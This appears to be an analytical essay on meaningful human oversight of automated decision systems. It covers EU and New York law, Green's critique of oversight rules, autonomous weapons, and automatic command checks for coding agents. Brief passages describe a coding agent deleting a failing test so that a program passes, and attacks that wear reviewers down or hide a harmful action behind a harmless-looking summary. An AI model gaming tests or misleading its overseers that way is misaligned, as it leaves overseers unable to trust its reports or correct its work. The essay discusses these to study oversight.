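The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate most significant decisions, so people have lost the stronger protection of a ban. Instead, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations now have less reason to pretend that a person decided, because admitting to automation usually means providing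 these safeguards rather than stopping.

The benefit advances described earlier show how the test might apply. A DWP staff member who examines a flagged request without seeing the score, and can approve it, is probably meaningfully involved. If nobody looks at an unflagged request, its approval is likely to be solely automated.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many of those that organisations use in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Its Article 14 requires developers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

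- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and detect and deal with faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify any the deployer should carry out, and explain them in the instructions. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk.

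This division is sensible, but it could leave a gap. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool displays clear reasons for each score and includes an override button. The employer trains its recruiters, then gives each of them 400 applications a day, or a little over a minute per application. The provider can cite the button and the employer can cite the training, but neither has made sure that the recruiters have time to use them. A regulator could argue that the recruiters lack the "necessary support", but Article 14 sets no minimum for review time or for the share of errors caught.

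Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since people can know about the bias and still follow a wrong answer. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

The EU has postponed these duties, so nobody has tested them in practice. They will apply to systems for listed uses, such as hiring, from December 2027, and to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws from August 2028. Until then, Article 22 remains the more important rule for most people who want to challenge an automated decision in the EU.

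### How New York employers can stay outside the law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated hiring tools only if they "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Employers that use a covered tool must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates, but the law doesn't require human oversight.

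An employer can therefore fall outside the law by saying that its recruiters consider other things and give them at least as much weight. This can be true even if the tool decides who gets the job. Suppose an employer gives the tool's score a weight of 30%, and an interview and a rating for experience 35% each, all marked out of 10. If every candidate gets 7 or 8 for both the interview and experience, those two criteria together can separate candidates by at most 0.7 points. If the tool's scores range from 0 to 10, they can separate candidates by up to 3 points, so the tool largely determines the ranking although it has the smallest weight.

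In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and some may have decided that their recruiters keep enough discretion for the law not to apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from those that ignore the law.

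The city's own checks weren't much more informative. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller re-examined 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed. The agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible ones. If every employer that uses a scoring tool had to register it, whatever weight it gives the score, the city would at least know which employers to check.

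### Do oversight rules make things worse?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even where organisations comply. Officials who expect a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes may feel safe adopting one they wouldn't trust on its own. If the person can't catch those mistakes reliably, the rule has made a bad system look acceptable.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when they sentence people. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that such a tool is pointless unless it can change some sentences, and that it then needs to be good enough to do so. The objection is strong, though a score could legitimately decide a few close cases without determining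 the rest.

Oversight can also shift blame from the people who make or choose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but Green is right that the people who chose such an unreliable system had more responsibility for the arrest.

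Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
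| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would first test the combination in experiments, preferably with members of the public and then with its own staff. It would publish the results and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. It would also keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council approves it.

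This process would probably have stopped Robodebt, because a simple test would have exposed the problem with averaging. But it depends on honest evidence, and Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about the scheme. Experiments can also miss what staff do in real cases. In Allegheny County, call screeners resisted faulty scores partly because they had heard the allegations themselves. A laboratory test might not give participants that information.

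### Someone to appeal to

The best reply to Green is that a right to human review gives people someone to appeal to. Even a well-tested algorithm will be wrong about some people, and approval by a city council doesn't help a driver whose account is closed by mistake. Green accepts part of this, citing the philosopher and computer scientist Reuben Binns's argument that treating people as individuals requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics or context. Green also doesn't want governments simply to remove human oversight.

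An appeal can also give the reviewer information that the software lacked, such as a driver's explanation that a closed road caused a detour. So Green's evidence that people are bad at second-guessing algorithms weakens the case for appeals less than the case for routine approvals.

Green replies that people have to ask for such a review after the harm has happened, and many don't know how or can't afford to. The low appeal rate among American insurance customers supports this. Governments therefore need both institutional oversight to keep bad systems out of use and appeals to correct individual mistakes.

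An appeal is worth little if the person hearing it can't change the result, or if the affected person doesn't know what to argue. BDK Advokati reports that Uber, in its messages to the three drivers who won their case, mentioned fraud without giving details and said the decision was final.

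## What would make human control meaningful?

How British data protection law treats a decision now depends on whether human involvement in it is "meaningful", but the law gives organisations little guidance on what that takes. Campaigners and philosophers have worked on the question for longer, mostly because of weapons that choose their own targets.

### From weapons to civilian AI

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three main objections to such weapons. The weapons may be unable to tell civilians from soldiers. Some critics, including the Holy See, think it is wrong for a machine to decide whether someone dies, however accurate it is. And if a weapon kills the wrong people, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, which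 philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, helped to turn these worries into the principle that "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of decisions to use lethal force. The idea of "meaningful" control won wide support, partly because the word describes the quality of a person's control and not just their place "in the loop".

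Supporters still disagreed about what the principle required. Some insisted a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thought commanders could keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures when deciding to use a weapon. Users of coding agents face a similar choice between approving every command and setting limits beforehand.

Governments haven't settled the matter. A week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The talks take place under a weapons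 convention that 128 countries have ratified. Its decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them.

There is also little public evidence about what soldiers do with these systems. ABC News reports that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently have been deployed in a few conflict zones, but not yet widely. Armies rarely let outsiders watch them choose targets, so there is no public equivalent of the fieldwork in the Dutch police. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officers examine the evidence before approving a strike or approve strikes as quickly as Cigna's doctors refused claims.

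The phrase "meaningful human control" has spread to civilian systems. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued in 2018 that transport, health care and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do, and used self-driving cars as their first example. The concept remains vague and contested in law, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*.

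### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Someone acting out of a phobia causes their own actions but can't change them, even when they see a good reason to. A machine can be out of control in a similar way, so they propose two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

The tracking condition requires the system, including the people who operate it, to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or the relevant facts were different. A system can give the right answers and still fail this condition. Most of the wolf photos used to train one image classifier had snow in the background, so it learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow and would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

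Robodebt had the same kind of fault. Mia, the invented claimant, earned $1,600 a fortnight for half the year and nothing while she was on benefits. A second invented claimant earned $800 every fortnight and hid it while claiming the same benefit for the same months. Only he was overpaid, which is what mattered in law, but averaging gives them identical debts because they earned the same amount over the year.

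The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example in which nobody meets both requirements. A weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intends harm.

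The person who meets the tracing condition needn't be the one closest to the machine. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, a designer or commander can exercise control through an earlier decision. Changing a system's surroundings can also help keep it under control. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control on a road with separate bike lanes.

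Whether a system is under meaningful human control depends heavily on whose reasons it should track, and the theory leaves this open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't obey the laws of war. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander can answer for the unlawful attack. By that reasoning, one could argue that Robodebt was under the control of officials who wanted to recover money and kept averaging incomes despite a legal warning.

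*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter view, in which a system must respond to reasons that justify an action, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge. Robodebt clearly fails on that view. The stricter view is closer to what most people want from human control, but under it, people who disagree about what is right will also disagree about whether a system is under control.

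Both conditions are also hard to apply. *Meaningful human control* (2021) calls them high-level requirements and says that designers need more specific properties. Researchers have begun to measure control in partly automated cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines questionnaires with records of driver behavior. The combination makes sense because a driver can feel in control of a car that isn't responding to what she wants.

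### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start with the person who does the overseeing and ask what she needs in order to reduce risks. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing, and give four conditions:

- **Power to change the outcome.** A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does a right to object if the organisation ignores objections.
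- **Adequate knowledge.** She needs to know enough about the system and the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** She must be able to decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars may be unable to keep her mind on the job if nothing ever happens.
- **Fitting intentions.** She has to want to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have everything else on this list and use it to reject applicants of colour whom the system ranked highly.

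In Sterz and colleagues' account, power, knowledge and self-control together make someone morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. They accept that people can meet the conditions to different degrees, and they don't try to say how much is enough. Almost every reviewer has some power and some knowledge, so without a threshold the conditions are of limited use in deciding who is an effective overseer.

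Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions in a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They turn "adequate knowledge" into questions that an organisation can investigate: whether the right information reaches the overseer, whether she notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. She also needs the authority and skill to intervene, and the intervention has to be practical in the time available.

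Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding form of oversight they describe is a handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails. Catching errors is harder because the person has to notice that something is wrong. The most demanding form requires the person and the system to do better together than either would alone. When they applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

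### Three cases compared

The table applies these criteria to the person who formally makes the decision in three cases: the Dutch crime predictions at the station in the ethnography, the sepsis tool at Duke, and an agent that asks its user to approve commands.

| Criterion | Dutch police manager | Doctor using Sepsis Watch | User of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Patrols followed the intelligence officers' reasons | Mostly, since the doctor considers the whole patient | The agent follows the request, but perhaps not its purpose |
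| Tracing | Nobody both understood the process and expected to answer for it | The doctor can answer for the diagnosis | The user can, if she understands the work |
| Power | Yes | Yes | Yes, until an action causes permanent damage |
| Knowledge | Poor | Good about the patient, limited about the score | Often poor |
| Self-control | No clear problem | Probably, though the department is busy | Attention may fade over a session |
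| Intentions | Probably good | Good | Good, but she also wants to finish |
| Less harm | Unknown | The fieldwork didn't measure it | Testers stopped 14% of dangerous commands |

The Dutch justice minister's assurance that the police always needed human judgement fits the row on power, because a manager could refuse to send a patrol. It fits the row on knowledge much less well, because the managers didn't know that the advice no longer came from the model and could not have explained the model either.

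When the intelligence officers replaced the predictions, they probably improved tracking by making patrols more responsive to things the police cared about, such as recent arrests. But they also made tracing responsibility harder, because they hid the source of their advice and a manager still credited the algorithm.

The official account of Sepsis Watch is more accurate. The doctor decides whether to treat a patient for sepsis and can examine the patient first. But the account omits the nurse, who can delay a warning, so the four conditions have to be applied to the nurse as well.

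*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* emphasises the difference between fulfilling a user's immediate request and serving the reasons behind it. For example, a coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests could delete the test that fails. The user would get what she literally asked for, but she wanted a program that works.

The criteria conflict most over the automatic check that now replaces most approvals in Claude Code. Sterz and colleagues' conditions don't show which arrangement is better, because under them many of the testers who approved dangerous commands weren't effective overseers, and most commands now have no overseer at all. Measuring the harm favors the check, which caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. The check could also satisfy tracking and tracing if it responds to what users want and somebody at the company understands it and answers for it.

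Judging oversight by its results also avoids having to decide whether people had adequate knowledge. The participants in the heart-sound trial were free to reject the AI's answers and presumably wanted to be right, but they often followed a failing AI anyway. If their mistakes are the only evidence that they lacked adequate knowledge, that condition can't help an organisation predict who will fail. But results can mislead too, because harm can fall for reasons unrelated to oversight, as the burglaries near the Dutch station may have done.

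### The moral crumple zone

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that people can remain in the loop, or legally liable, without being able to steer a system effectively. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how, after an accident, such people can take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

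One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted.

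Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had given them a misleading control room, and managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish argues that "human error" in such reports usually means the operator's error, not errors by designers or managers.

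Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the technicians couldn't see that it had malfunctioned. By the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a highly publicised accident, when operator error is the easiest explanation.

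We can use Sterz and colleagues' conditions to check whether blame is fair. The operators at Three Mile Island had the power to change the outcome but lacked the necessary knowledge, so they bear less responsibility than the headline suggested. Several people can be responsible for the same risk, so criticising an operator doesn't require excusing the designers, or vice versa.

Holding people responsible for a system they can't influence may not make them more careful. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less informed, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice. If workers react the same way, holding them responsible will give an organisation someone to blame but do little to prevent another accident.

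### Repairing individual review

Most of the reviewers who did badly in the studies of real work lacked something on Sterz and colleagues' list. Cigna's doctors had too little time, and the Dutch benefits staff had too little information. These failures don't show what people could do with enough time, information and authority. Reviewers can also use facts that no designer thought to give the model, as Allegheny's call screeners did when they listened to an allegation, and an organisation that gives up on review loses that ability.

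Sterz and colleagues suggest training reviewers on the system's errors and avoiding conflicts between their duties. For example, a personnel manager whose job is to find the best candidates may be reluctant to correct unfairness by inviting people who look weaker on paper. Faas and colleagues add that motivating, satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have the right intentions.

Mitchell and colleagues propose software that prompts reviewers at high-stakes moments to say what evidence would change their minds. If a reviewer missed an error planted to test her, the employer could give her a break or more training. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who feared this might concentrate on finding planted errors instead of real ones.

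Participants in the heart-sound trial had plenty of time and still deferred to the AI, so an organisation shouldn't assume that better conditions have fixed the problem. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the reviewers' success rate as something to measure, or at least to state openly as an assumption, and reports it along with the workload and the cost. If the success rate stays low after a serious attempt to fix the problem, that is strong evidence for doing something else.

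### Moving control to institutions and design

Changing a rule or a threshold corrects thousands of cases, while a reviewer corrects one at a time. More careful staff would not have saved Mia under the manual version of Robodebt, because the rule itself was wrong. It therefore makes sense to put more effort into the decisions that shape a system, and to require evidence before anyone uses it, as Green proposes. Tracking and tracing allow for this, because under them people can exercise control long before a particular case arises.

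A procedure doesn't guarantee that anyone understands what they are approving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. Among other things, she would need to know whether civilians might be nearby, whether the enemy could take over the software, how well her staff were trained and whether they could switch the weapon off immediately. Telling her to consider all this doesn't make her able to do it. A welfare agency's board has much the same problem when it approves a model after reading a short summary.

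Institutions can also hide their mistakes, as Australian officials did when the Ombudsman asked about averaging. Control at this level works only if outsiders can see the evidence and someone has the power to act on it. It also needs information from staff lower down. Moderators and intelligence officers noticed problems that only others could fix, and those people often didn't listen.

### Leaving routine checks to software

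People are bad at making hundreds of similar decisions, and software doesn't get tired. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for using automated checks and limited permissions to keep an AI system's activity within bounds people can assess, and for directing human attention to more consequential decisions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has told US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. The test of Claude Code's automatic check is good evidence for this approach, at least for catching dangerous commands.

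One way to divide the work more precisely between software and people is to have the software produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which this method made decisions more accurate in certain tasks.

Even with the 95% guarantee, the right answer could be missing from about 50 of every 1,000 sets, and a person who has to choose from the set can't correct those errors. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the ones used to calibrate the software, so it could fail without warning if the cases changed.

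Somebody also has to decide what counts as uncertain or high-impact, and that choice matters more than any single review. Attackers may try to exploit the arrangement too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. Using software for routine checks would help with tiredness, but reviewers who see only the difficult cases would still depend on accurate descriptions of them.

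### Not deploying the system

Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't achievable. The safest answer is not to use the system. If nobody can recognise its errors, adding a reviewer would mostly provide someone to blame, because the organisation still couldn't correct the errors or find out whether the system is good enough to work without correction.

This argument is weaker when people can't check each decision but can measure the results. Nobody watches a Waymo car continuously, but the company can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Refusing to use a system also has drawbacks, because the people who would otherwise do the work make mistakes too.

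The case for refusing a system is strongest where mistakes are irreversible and the truth is hard to establish afterwards. Autonomous weapons often meet both conditions. An appeal can't help someone a weapon has killed, and the two sides in a war may never agree on whether that person was a civilian. The case is much weaker for a system that suggests which benefit claims to examine, if the office can pay people quickly, check random claims and reverse its mistakes.

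### Evidence that would decide between them

A benefits office could test several of these positions together. It could take old claims with well-established answers, plant some further errors, and assign the claims at random to five arrangements:

- the old procedure without the model
- the model alone
- the model with its usual reviewers
- the model with reviewers who have more time, information and authority
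- the model with an automatic check that sends doubtful claims to a person

The office would then count the wrong refusals, the wrong payments and the hours of work. If the better-equipped reviewers corrected most of the errors that the usual reviewers missed, that would support improving the review process. If the automatic check left just as few errors and took a tenth of the time, it would be hard to justify having people read every claim. If every arrangement with the model did more harm than the old procedure, the office shouldn't use the model.

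Old claims can't show what a claimant would have said on the phone, or whether reviewers lose their skills. The office would have to follow the trial with several months of live cases, and test the reviewers without the model at the beginning and end.

Institutional control needs a different test, because an office can't assign it claim by claim. A government could give some regional offices, chosen by lot, an independent audit team and a direct way for staff to report faults. Testers would put the same fault, such as a broken data feed, into a working copy of each office's system and count the days until someone with authority repaired it. In Allegheny, staff resisted many of the wrong scores, but the faulty database queries still lasted more than a year, so good individual review can't replace this measurement.

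These trials would not persuade someone who thinks a machine should never decide whether a person dies. That objection doesn't depend on how often the machine is wrong, so supporters of autonomous weapons have to answer it with a moral argument.
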